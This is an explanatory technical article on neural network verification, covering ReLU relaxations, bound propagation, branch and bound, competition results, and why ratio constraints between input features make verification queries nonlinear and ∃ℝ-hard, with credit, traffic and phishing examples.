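# Verifying neural networks under nonlinear input constraints: ratios between features, linear over-approximation, incremental linearisation and two-copy encodings

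## What does a neural network verifier prove, and which input constraints can it accept?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights and a formal statement of the requirement, and either proves that the requirement holds for the whole set or produces an input that breaks it. Researchers have run verifiers on networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, predict power flows, classify images and detect malware.

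A proof of this kind is only as useful as the input set it covers. Most verifiers were designed for sets defined by linear inequalities, very often just a lower and an upper limit for each input. Real inputs seldom vary that freely. For example, a credit-scoring network might take a person's income, debt and debt-to-income ratio. Income and debt determine the ratio, so most combinations of three numbers within the limits describe no possible applicant.

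### Queries and answers

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its outputs layer by layer. Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). Output neurons usually return z itself. Since the ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) states the verification problem in a form that is still useful. Given a network that computes a function f, and a set of linear constraints over its inputs x and outputs y, the task is to find values with y = f(x) that meet all the constraints, or conclude that none exist. Such a problem is called a query, and it includes the negation of the requirement to be proved. For example, to prove that y never exceeds 2.5 on some input set, the query combines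 the input constraints, the network and the condition y > 2.5. A result of "satisfiable" means that some input in the set breaks the requirement, while "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists and the requirement holds.

A network small enough to check by hand will do for the rest. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = max(0, z₁)
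- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The largest value of y is 2, which it reaches everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1. The query with y > 2.5 is therefore unsatisfiable. With y > 1.5 it is satisfiable, and the point (1, 0) is a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always settles the query given enough time. A sound verifier need not be complete, since one that returned "unknown" to every query would still be sound. SobolBox, an entrant in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, can declare a false property proved. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and returns "unsatisfiable" when the output range it has found excludes a violation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, quote its developer's description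 of those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, is both sound and complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers' entry in the previous year's report, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

A "sound" verifier's proof may not strictly apply to the deployed network. Many verifiers treat the network as a function over the real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic and rounds at every step. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a paper on the standard language for writing queries, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) chose to allow such verifiers. Users can declare a query's variables as real numbers, which explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding.

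### From one ReLU to a whole network

A verifier can handle a ReLU exactly by splitting it into two cases: either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z. Each case consists of linear constraints, so once every ReLU has been assigned a case, as Ehlers showed, the whole query becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A ReLU whose argument keeps one sign over the whole input set needs no split. Each of the others, called unstable, can double the number of cases. The aircraft networks mentioned above (ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark) have 300 ReLUs each, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

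The cheaper way is to replace the ReLU by a set of linear inequalities that contains it. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then every point on the ReLU's graph satisfies

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality sets the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) as an upper bound. The three inequalities enclose a triangle, which gives the triangle relaxation its name, and no smaller convex set contains the graph. The triangle's area is u·|l|/2, so halving both bounds on z cuts the area to a quarter.

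Any property that holds throughout the triangle also holds for the network, so the method is sound. But the network cannot produce most of the points in the triangle. In the small example, both arguments range from −2 to 2, and the third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding this inequality for the two neurons gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which proves y ≤ 3 without splitting. The relaxation cannot prove y ≤ 2.5, because at the input (1, 0) it allows h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, while in the real network both values are 1. Such a point is called a spurious counterexample.

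The bounds l and u usually come from bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer. The crudest version, interval arithmetic, carries only the two numbers forward. It gives h₁ and h₂ a range of 0 to 2 each, and so y a range of 0 to 4, because it lets x₂ be 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other. Linear bound propagation carries linear functions instead and substitutes them back to the inputs, so x₂ cancels, as it did in the calculation that gave 3. The best-known method of this sort is CROWN. It is incomplete, as MathWorks notes in its software documentation, because its bounds are generally wider than the true range. The lower bound h ≥ αz on a ReLU holds for any α between 0 and 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN tunes α by gradient ascent to tighten the result, which takes more memory and time. Ehlers had tightened bounds by solving two linear programs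 per neuron, with the query's own constraints included. Bound propagation is somewhat less precise than this but uses arithmetic that graphics processors do very fast.

In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the query and, if the bound is too loose to settle it, splits the query in two, typically on the sign of one unstable ReLU, and bounds each half. For the earlier requirement y ≤ 2.5, the verifier can split on z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero and y is at most z₂/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so that half is settled. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on z₂. One part then has y = 2x₁ and the other y = x₁ + x₂, and neither can exceed 2. The verifier has settled the query by checking three cases instead of all four combinations of signs. On large networks, the hope is that the bounds settle nearly all the branches early. The method is complete because the search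 ends even if they never do, since there are finitely many combinations and each is a linear program. Some verifiers split the range of an input instead, which tends to work well when there are few inputs. PyRAT does this on small networks and splits ReLUs on larger ones.

Deciding linear queries over ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a guess of the right case for every ReLU can be checked with one linear program. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of three-part logical clauses can be satisfied. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, does this with inputs between 0 and 1 standing for the Boolean variables. A clause such as "a or b or not c" can become a neuron max(0, c − a − b), which equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. A second output can add up x − max(0,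 2x − 1) over all inputs, which is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. The query has a solution exactly when the logical formula does. So unless P = NP, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some queries, however it splits the cases. Those queries need not be ones people care about, or even ones in the benchmark. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 of the benchmark's instances, which had formulas of up to 100 variables.

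### Boxes, polytopes and nonlinear sets

Everything so far used a box, the simplest input set, in which each feature has its own fixed lower and upper limits. A polytope also allows linear inequalities that relate features to one another. In a network traffic record, for example, forward bytes plus backward bytes equal total bytes, and the smallest packet is no larger than the average one. A nonlinear set has at least one constraint that linear inequalities cannot express exactly, such as one feature being equal to the product of two others.

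Boxes are the most common input constraint in practice. Among the VNN-COMP benchmarks, the sentence classifiers use boxes in a 30-dimensional space, the control certificates use a lower and an upper limit on each state variable, and the usual image benchmarks let each pixel vary by up to a fixed amount. Boxes are popular partly because they are fast to handle. Linear bound propagation ends with a linear function of the inputs, which can be maximised over a box without any search by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise. Over a polytope, the same step needs a linear program or a further round of optimisation. Polytopes were never difficult for verifiers that solve linear programs anyway, and Ehlers's definition already allows any linear constraint over the inputs.

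A verifier that accepts only boxes can still handle a polytope if the user encodes the extra inequalities in the network. The designers of LinearizeNN, a benchmark built on an aircraft taxiing controller, had to do something close to this. The query language of the time could not express their requirement, which compared the output with a linear function of the input, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer and a linear layer that does the comparison. Nine of the tools that Ladner and colleagues evaluated settled all 60 instances. An input inequality can be encoded in the same way, as an extra output that must be at most zero. This encoding is exact, but a verifier that uses the inequality only at the output computes its bounds on the hidden neurons over the whole box, including the part that the inequality excludes.

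The same technique can handle nonlinear formulas if the verifier has linear bounds for each operation in them. The power-flow benchmark ml4acopf places squares, sines and cosines inside the network to measure how badly a predicted solution violates physical laws. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances, and PyRAT settled 40. However, these formulas are used to check the output and don't restrict which inputs the verifier considers.

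Nonlinear input constraints are harder to handle. If a constraint contains a product of two features, choosing a case for every ReLU no longer leaves a linear program, so the completeness argument above fails. If a verifier accepts only linear constraints, someone must first replace the nonlinear constraint with linear ones. Marabou, which has a refinement mode for nonlinear functions, is one of the exceptions. All verifiers support boxes and many support polytopes, but support for nonlinear input sets is patchy.

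### What a query can state and what a tool can solve

The query language now allows more than most of the tools support. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on the field's mailing list in December 2025. Its grammar, as Roy and colleagues describe it, builds arithmetic expressions from constants and variables with addition, subtraction and multiplication, compares them with the six usual relations, and joins the comparisons with "and" and "or". The grammar allows two input variables to be multiplied, but it has no division operator. To say that a ratio r equals debt over income, an author has to write that r times income equals debt, which is equivalent as long as income is not zero.

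Sources disagree on whether this is new. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements. They can both be right in a sense, because version 1.0 had no formal syntax and each team wrote its own parser, with inconsistent results. A verifier may still be unable to solve a query that the format allows. At VNN-COMP 2026, the tools handled most version 2.0 files and used the version 1.0 file when they met a construct they did not support.

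The competition has also tightened its rule for counterexamples. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints with no numerical tolerance, although an output may miss its threshold by up to 0.0001 without a penalty. Box constraints are easy to satisfy exactly, but an equation such as r times income equals debt may have no exact floating-point solution near a real-valued one, so a tool could find a genuine counterexample and still fail the check.

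VNN-COMP is the best available measure of how well the tools handle the queries they accept. For the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. A newcomer, Vibecheck, finished close behind. Its developers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, and the organisers then rescaled the points so that each of the 24 benchmarks counted for at most 100.

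| Tool (main track, 2026) | Score out of 2,400 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple, which placed ninth, is a minimal baseline that runs a standard search for counterexamples, then bound propagation without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but just over a quarter as many proofs. Weaker hardware explains some of the gap, but the pattern also fits the theory, since finding a bad input is often easy and proving that none exists usually requires branching.

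Some queries remain hard even when the input set is a box. The winner settled 38 of 60 robustness queries for image classifiers, which were chosen to include some that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. The results provide less evidence about nonlinear input sets. One benchmark in the secondary track, on adaptive cruise control, has "non linear" in its name and exists only in the new query format. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of its instances, Vibecheck and PyRAT 49 each, and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, 19. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark from its proposers, and its name alone doesn't show whether the nonlinearity is in the input constraints, the output requirement or somewhere else.

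## When does a ratio between features make the problem nonlinear?

Many ratio constraints become linear after multiplying both sides by the denominator. A constraint remains nonlinear if this step leaves a product of two quantities that both vary within the query. *Beyond Bits* (Miltzow, 2026), an introduction to computing with real numbers, shows that a program can always avoid division by storing each number as a numerator and a denominator, though this requires extra multiplications. Whether a ratio constraint leads to a product of unknowns depends on what the query holds fixed.

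### Ratios that stay linear

Suppose a bank wants a guarantee only for applicants whose debt D is between 0.1 and 0.4 times their income I. If income is positive, 0.1 ≤ D/I ≤ 0.4 is equivalent to 0.1·I ≤ D ≤ 0.4·I. In general, when x₂ is positive, a ≤ x₁/x₂ ≤ b becomes a·x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ b·x₂. These two inequalities are linear with constant coefficients, so they restrict the input box to a polytope, and any verifier that accepts polytopes can use them. The denominator can also be a sum. For example, a cap on a share, x₁/(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0.3, becomes 0.7·x₁ ≤ 0.3·x₂ when the total is positive.

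The ratio form and the multiplied-out form differ when x₂ = 0. The ratio then has no value, but the multiplied-out form forces x₁ = 0 and so allows the point (0, 0). Any property proved over this slightly larger set also holds for the original set, but a counterexample at (0, 0) is not a valid input. The usual remedy is to set a positive lower limit on the denominator, such as one packet or one cent. A strict x₂ > 0 would also work in theory, since linear programs with strict inequalities can still be solved in polynomial time, as *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes.

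Some denominators, such as a company's net profit, can be negative as well as positive. Multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, so a ≤ x₁/x₂ ≤ b now means that one of two cases holds:

- x₂ > 0 and a·x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ b·x₂
- x₂ < 0 and b·x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ a·x₂

Together the cases form a bow tie with its centre point missing. That shape isn't a polytope, but linear inequalities describe each half, so the exact treatment needs only one extra case. The query format of Roy and colleagues has an "or" for this purpose. But according to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), off-the-shelf verifiers accept only linear queries in a normal form, where "and" joins the constraints that concern inputs alone. A user can instead run one query for each sign of the denominator, and the requirement holds if both are unsatisfiable. With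 k such ratios, each over its own denominator, there can be 2ᵏ sign combinations, much as with unstable ReLUs.

### Ratios that multiply two unknowns

The credit-scoring network from the previous section takes debt D, income I and the ratio R = D/I as three separate inputs. R is a derived feature, one computed from other features. Multiplying out gives D = I·R. This equation is bilinear, meaning it is linear in I when R is fixed and in R when I is fixed, but not when both vary. Zero income is again a special case, because the equation then forces D = 0 and lets R take any value. If the dataset records a default ratio for people without income, that default needs a separate case.

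The same ratio can make one query nonlinear but not another. If an applicant's income is fixed at 3, the equation becomes D = 3·R, which is linear, so a polytope can express a query about changes in this person's debt. The constraints also stay linear if the network takes R as input without D or I. If income lies between 2 and 4 and debt between 2 and 8, then R can take every value from 0.5 to 4, and an interval describes it exactly.

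A network that takes I and R but not D is an intermediate case. Limits on debt, say from 3 to 6, become 3 ≤ I·R ≤ 6. The lower limit, I·R ≥ 3, describes a convex region on the upper side of a hyperbola, where the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the region. The region described by the upper limit, I·R ≤ 6, is not convex, because it contains (2, 3) and (6, 1) but not their midpoint (4, 2), where the product is 8.

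Products also arise when a query compares two ratios, even if neither ratio is a feature. With positive denominators, x₁/x₂ ≤ x₃/x₄ becomes x₁·x₄ ≤ x₃·x₂. An example is the condition that an applicant's debt-to-income ratio is no higher than a co-applicant's. A shared denominator cancels, so comparing forward and backward bytes per second within one connection only requires comparing the bytes. Ratios from two different inputs usually have no shared denominator, so the products usually remain when a property compares ratios across two copies of a network.

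| Constraint (denominators positive unless stated) | After multiplying out | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ x₁/x₂ ≤ b | a·x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ b·x₂ | linear |
| a ≤ x₁/x₂ ≤ b, x₂ of either sign | a pair of inequalities for each sign | two linear cases |
| x₃ = x₁/x₂, with x₂ or x₃ fixed | x₁ = constant × the other | linear |
| x₃ = x₁/x₂, all three varying | x₁ = x₂·x₃ | bilinear equation |
| x₁/x₂ ≤ x₃/x₂ | x₁ ≤ x₃ | linear |
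| x₁/x₂ ≤ x₃/x₄ | x₁·x₄ ≤ x₃·x₂ | bilinear inequality |

### Why linear inequalities cannot describe the product exactly

Let income I range over [2, 4] and the debt-to-income ratio R over [1, 2], with debt D = I·R. The points (I, R, D) = (2, 2, 4) and (4, 1, 4) both satisfy this constraint. Their midpoint, (3, 1.5, 4), violates it because 3 × 1.5 is 4.5, not 4. The midpoint would describe an applicant with an income of 3, a debt of 4 and a recorded ratio of 1.5, when the true ratio is about 1.33.

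If a linear inequality holds at both allowed points, it also holds at their midpoint, because its left-hand side there is the average of its values at the two points. Any set of linear inequalities must therefore either admit the impossible applicant, in which case the verifier may return a spurious counterexample, or exclude at least one of the two possible applicants, in which case a proof no longer covers everyone. Extra helper variables don't change this, because projecting a polytope onto fewer variables always gives another convex set.

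Comparisons between ratios fail in the same way. Suppose the rule is that the first person's ratio is at most the second's. One allowed record has ratios of 1/1 and 3/3, and another has 4/2 and 2/1, so the two ratios are equal in each record. Averaging the records entry by entry gives 2.5/1.5 and 2.5/2, or about 1.67 and 1.25, which breaks the rule. The same arithmetic underlies Simpson's paradox, where a comparison that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data.

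Splitting the problem into finitely many cases cannot make D = I·R linear, although it worked for ReLUs and for denominators of either sign. Along a straight line on which I and R both change, their product contains a squared term while D changes at a constant rate, so the line leaves the surface D = I·R. Only lines with I or R fixed stay on the surface, so each of its convex pieces is a line segment or a single point, and finitely many of these cannot cover it. Splitting the ranges of I and R makes a linear description more accurate but never exact. At the midpoint of two allowed points, the error in D is a quarter of the product of their differences in I and R, ignoring sign. In the example, this is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, the gap between 4.5 and 4.

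### What feature scaling changes

Networks rarely receive raw incomes and debts. The usual preprocessing is standardisation, which subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Write i, r and d for the standardised features, μ for the means and σ for the standard deviations. Substituting into D = I·R gives

μ_D + σ_D·d = μ_I·μ_R + μ_R·σ_I·i + μ_I·σ_R·r + σ_I·σ_R·i·r

The equation now has linear terms in i and r and a constant, but it still contains the product i·r. Scaling to a fixed range has the same effect. If I in [2, 4], R in [1, 2] and D in [2, 8] are each mapped to [−1, 1], the constraint becomes d = (3i + 3r + i·r − 1)/6. No choice of constants can remove the product, because shifting and stretching the axes keeps straight lines straight and so cannot turn a curved surface into a flat one.

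Standardisation makes mistakes easier. The query applies to the network's scaled inputs, so it must use the same means and standard deviations as the preprocessing code. Dividing the scaled debt by the scaled income does not give the scaled ratio. Scaled income is also negative for everyone below the mean, even though their real income is positive, so a check on the denominator's sign must use the original units. Bounding the ratio by constants still gives linear constraints after scaling, but they usually gain a constant term.

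For positive features, taking logarithms turns D = I·R into the equivalent linear equation log D = log I + log R. If the network was trained on the logarithms of all three features, the constraint is an ordinary linear equation between its inputs. If the network takes raw values, a layer of exponentials must be added before the first weights to convert the logarithms back. The input set is then a polytope, but the added layer means the network is no longer piecewise linear.

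Exponentials are harder to reason about exactly than products. Teuber and colleagues list safety verification as decidable for networks built from polynomial pieces, but not for the wider class that includes the sigmoid, an activation function defined with an exponential. Approximate answers are easier to obtain. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites an earlier result that reachability analysis with a stated error tolerance is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation function, meaning one with bounded slope. An exponential meets this condition on a bounded range.

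Taking logarithms also makes sums nonlinear. The constraint total bytes = forward bytes + backward bytes is linear in raw units but nonlinear in logarithms. Miltzow and Schmiermann (2021), in *On Classifying Continuous Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, use the logarithm trick to argue that multiplication constraints alone are probably not among the hardest. The difficulty comes from combining products with sums, and a neural network already contains sums because its first layer adds weighted features.

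### How much harder the query becomes

With linear constraints, the query is in NP because a list of which case each ReLU is in is a short certificate for a "satisfiable" answer. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this in detail. The list can also include the sign of each denominator, so the query stays in NP when ratios are bounded by constants.

The argument fails for a bilinear equation because products remain after every case has been chosen. Offering the counterexample itself as the certificate doesn't work either. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational solution of manageable length, but a query with products may not. For example, if a query combines D = I·R with the linear conditions R = I and D = 2, the only positive solution has I = √2, which is irrational. Even a rational solution can be too long,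 because a chain of equations can square 1/2 repeatedly, and after 20 squarings the result needs about a million binary digits.

Problems of this kind have their own complexity class, ∃ℝ (pronounced "exists R"). Its defining problem, the existential theory of the reals, is to decide whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not", has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains every problem that a computer can translate into this one in polynomial time. It includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Miltzow also describes ∃ℝ as a version of NP in which the certificate may contain real numbers and the checking program does exact arithmetic on them. Queries with ratio equations fit this description because the counterexample serves as the certificate, and the checker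 runs the network on it and tests every constraint. These queries are therefore no harder than ∃ℝ, and an exact algorithm can solve them.

They are also no easier in the worst case, and the proof needs only a very restricted problem called ETR-INV. *The Art Gallery Problem is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow, 2017) introduced ETR-INV to study how many guards are needed to watch over a polygonal gallery. It proved the problem ∃ℝ-complete, which means that ETR-INV is in ∃ℝ and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) defines ETR-INV as deciding whether real variables, each between 1/2 and 2, can satisfy a list of constraints of the form x + y = z or x·y = 1. The 2017 definition also allowed x = 1, but Miltzow points out that this is unnecessary, since x·x = 1 has only one solution in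 the range.

Any instance of ETR-INV can be rewritten as a verification query with ratios:

1. Give the network one input feature for each variable, with limits 1/2 and 2, and one more feature u, fixed at 1.
2. Keep each constraint x + y = z as a linear constraint on the inputs.
3. Write each constraint x·y = 1 as the ratio y = u/x. The denominator is at least 1/2, so division by zero cannot occur.
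4. Let the network copy its inputs to its outputs, and take as the requirement that the first variable's output exceeds 2. Every input in the box breaks this requirement, so a counterexample is simply an input that meets the constraints.

The query is satisfiable exactly when the ETR-INV instance has a solution, and it is about as long as the instance. Verification with ratio equations is therefore hard for ∃ℝ even when the network is the identity function, which needs no ReLUs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* observes that without the ratios, verifying such a network is a linear programming problem, so it can be solved in polynomial time.

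Reciprocals and sums can express every polynomial equation, and Miltzow gives the steps. The difference 1/x − 1/(x + 1) equals 1/(x² + x), so taking its reciprocal and subtracting x leaves x². For x = 3, the difference is 1/12, the reciprocal is 12, and 12 − 3 = 9. Squares then give products, because (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. Most of the 2017 proof deals with shifting and shrinking the variables so that every intermediate value stays between 1/2 and 2.

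Therefore, no polynomial-time translation can turn every ratio query into one that today's complete verifiers accept, unless NP = ∃ℝ. This is a worst-case result, and the construction uses as many ratios as the instance has reciprocals, so it doesn't show that a credit model with three or four ratio features is hard to verify.

Narrowing the input ranges doesn't help, though. Wurm cites a theorem by Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth that ETR-INV remains ∃ℝ-complete when each variable has its own short interval, whose length shrinks as the number of variables grows. The four steps above work unchanged for that version, so confining a query to a small neighbourhood of one input doesn't put it back in NP.

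This hardness is not specific to ratios. Miltzow and Schmiermann proved that, under mild technical conditions, sums, simple bounds and any single curved equation in two variables are enough for ∃ℝ-completeness. A pair of inequalities can replace the equation if one curves outwards and the other inwards. Requiring only that x·y be within some small tolerance of 1, as for a rounded ratio, therefore does not avoid ∃ℝ-completeness. The tolerance band has two edges that curve in opposite ways, and a query can confine its variables to a small region near either edge, so the theorem still applies.

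One-sided constraints may be easier. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, a floor such as x·y ≥ 1, for positive x and y, gives a convex program, and convex programs have efficient approximation algorithms. Miltzow and Schmiermann would be very surprised if such programs were ∃ℝ-complete. With a cap such as x·y ≤ 1, the problem is NP-hard, but they leave open whether it is ∃ℝ-complete. In the credit example, a minimum debt is therefore easier to impose than a maximum debt on a network that takes only income and ratio.

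Wurm's theorem about identity networks concerns products of unknown weights and unknown inputs. In an ordinary query the weights are known, so each neuron multiplies unknown inputs by constants and the network contributes only linear conditions. If the weights are also uncertain, for example because a memory fault or an analog chip has altered them, each neuron multiplies two unknowns. Verification then becomes ∃ℝ-complete for identity networks, even if every weight may deviate only slightly from its intended value. Wurm concludes that the activation function determines the complexity of questions about inputs, while the arithmetic determines the complexity of questions about weights. The claim about inputs assumes that the input constraints are linear, as they are throughout Wurm's definitions. A ratio equation among the constraints multiplies unknown inputs by each other, even when the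 weights are known exactly.

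## Where do ratio constraints occur, and what goes wrong when they are left out?

Ratio features are common in tabular data, where each input is a record of quantities such as counts, durations and sums of money. Engineers often compute rates, averages and shares from these quantities and give the network both the raw and the computed values. The network then receives a ratio together with its numerator and denominator, and if all three vary, the constraint between them is nonlinear.

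### Derived features in traffic, congestion control and credit

Researchers often use the program CICFlowMeter to turn captured network packets into one record per connection, called a flow. Each record lists the flow's duration, its packet and byte counts in each direction, and rates and means computed from them. A flow with zero duration has no defined rate, and the public CIC-IDS2017 intrusion-detection files contain infinite values in such rows. A query has to exclude these flows or treat them as a separate case.

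Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, receives ratios but not the quantities used to compute them. For each short interval of time, it computes three statistics: the latency gradient (how fast delay is rising or falling), the latency ratio and the sending ratio. The network takes these statistics for the last ten intervals, 30 inputs in all, and outputs a change in the sending rate.

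| System | Derived feature | Formula | Are the parts also inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Bytes per second | total bytes / duration | yes |
| Flow records | Mean forward packet length | forward bytes / forward packets | yes |
| Aurora | Latency ratio | mean latency in the interval / lowest mean latency so far | no |
| Aurora | Sending ratio | packets sent / packets acknowledged | no |
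| Loan records | Monthly instalment | P·i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ) | yes |

In the last row, P is the loan amount, i the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332 a month. If the rate and term are fixed, the instalment is a constant times the loan amount, so the formula is linear. If the rate varies, the formula multiplies the amount by a curved function of the rate, which is harder to handle than a simple ratio.

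The loan features come from LCLD, a credit-scoring dataset built from the records of the American lender Lending Club. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives another of its rules as an example: a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. That rule is linear, but if the share of open accounts is also a feature, the constraint that defines it is nonlinear. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes LCLD as having nine nonlinear constraints, although its appendix gives the count as ten relations, seven of them nonlinear. It also treats 19 features that the lender controls as fixed. If the interest rate is one of them, the instalment formula becomes linear for each possible term, at least in queries about changes to a single application.

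The constraints on traffic data are sometimes all linear. The CTU dataset, which records normal and botnet traffic at a Czech university, has 756 features computed from packets, durations and bytes. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, identified 360 constraints on them, all linear. One kind reflects the maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. It limits a ratio, bytes/packets ≤ 1,500, but multiplying both sides by packets gives the linear constraint bytes ≤ 1,500·packets.

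Features that are shares of a common total also tend to follow linear rules. In a phishing dataset, one feature is the proportion of a page's links that are empty or lead back to the page, and another is the proportion that lead to other sites. These two cannot add up to more than 1. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, found that 99.9% of the dataset's records obey this rule. They also give an example of an attack that breaks such a relation, with 100% of a page's links empty and 20% external.

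### What goes wrong when a verifier bounds each feature alone

Suppose a bank wants to prove that its model never flags an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio R is at most 1.25. Income I is between 2 and 4 and R is between 1 and 1.25, so debt D is between 2 and 5. For simplicity, suppose the model flags an applicant when D − 1.5·I is positive.

Every real applicant in this range has D = I·R ≤ 1.25·I. Their score is therefore at most −0.25·I, which is at most −0.5, so the requirement holds. But a verifier given only the three intervals can return the counterexample I = 2, R = 1.25 and D = 5, with a score of 2. This counterexample is spurious because the debt is 2.5 times the income, while R is 1.25.

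In this case the single linear inequality D ≤ 1.25·I would exclude the impossible record. If the bank uses only the box, it might retrain a model that already meets the requirement, or give up on proving that it does. A person can check one counterexample by hand, but discarding it doesn't show that the model meets the requirement, because there may be a real counterexample elsewhere.

A property proved over the box holds for every real applicant, because the box contains them all. Ignoring relations between features can still make a true property impossible to prove.

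This assumes that the box contains all the real inputs of interest, which is easy to get wrong in robustness queries. These queries test whether the output stays the same when each feature moves slightly from a recorded value. Suppose an applicant has income 2, debt 4 and ratio 2, and income and debt can each change by up to 0.2. The ratio can then range from 3.8/2.2 to 4.2/1.8, or about 1.73 to 2.33. If the query allows the ratio to change by only 0.1, it excludes many realistic changes. For example, raising the income to 2.2 with the same debt lowers the ratio to 1.82, which is outside the box, so a proof over the box would be correct but would not cover this change.

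### How much the relations change robustness scores

The best evidence about the size of the effect comes from attack studies. An attack searches for a small change to a record that makes the model misclassify it. A successful attack provides a counterexample, but a failed one doesn't prove that none exists.

*Tabular Bench* compares more than 200 models on five datasets, with and without defences. Simonetto and colleagues attacked records from the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing pages or rejected loans, and allowed each record to move by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Some attacks took the relations between features into account and others ignored them. The score is robust accuracy, the percentage of records the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The table shows the results for two transformer-based networks with ordinary training, averaged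 over five runs.

| Dataset | Features | Relations | Model | No attack | Attack ignores relations | Attack respects relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (credit) | 28 | 9 | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| | | | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| URL (phishing) | 63 | 14 | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| | | | TabNet | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |
| WiDS (intensive-care survival) | 186 | 31 | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 74.6 | 45.9 |
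| | | | TabNet | 79.7 | 73.1 | 5.3 |
| CTU (botnets) | 756 | 360 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| | | | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

On the credit data, the attack that ignored the relations never fooled the models, while the one that respected them fooled the models almost every time. The unrestricted attack did worse, despite having more freedom, because the benchmark counts invalid records as failures, on the grounds that a real system would reject them, and this attack's records evidently broke the rules. The models' full scores therefore don't show that they resisted the attack.

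The opposite scoring rule, which counts invalid records as successes, would make the models look weaker than they are, just as a verifier makes a model look worse by reporting an impossible applicant. Neither score measures how the models handle valid records.

The unrestricted score doesn't rank models reliably. Across the credit models with ordinary training, its correlation with the constrained score was 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among models trained on adversarial examples, the correlation was 0.76. After adversarial training, TabTransformer scored 73.9% against the unrestricted attack and 70.3% against the constrained one, but VIME, a network that uses self-supervised learning, scored 65.5% and 10.4%.

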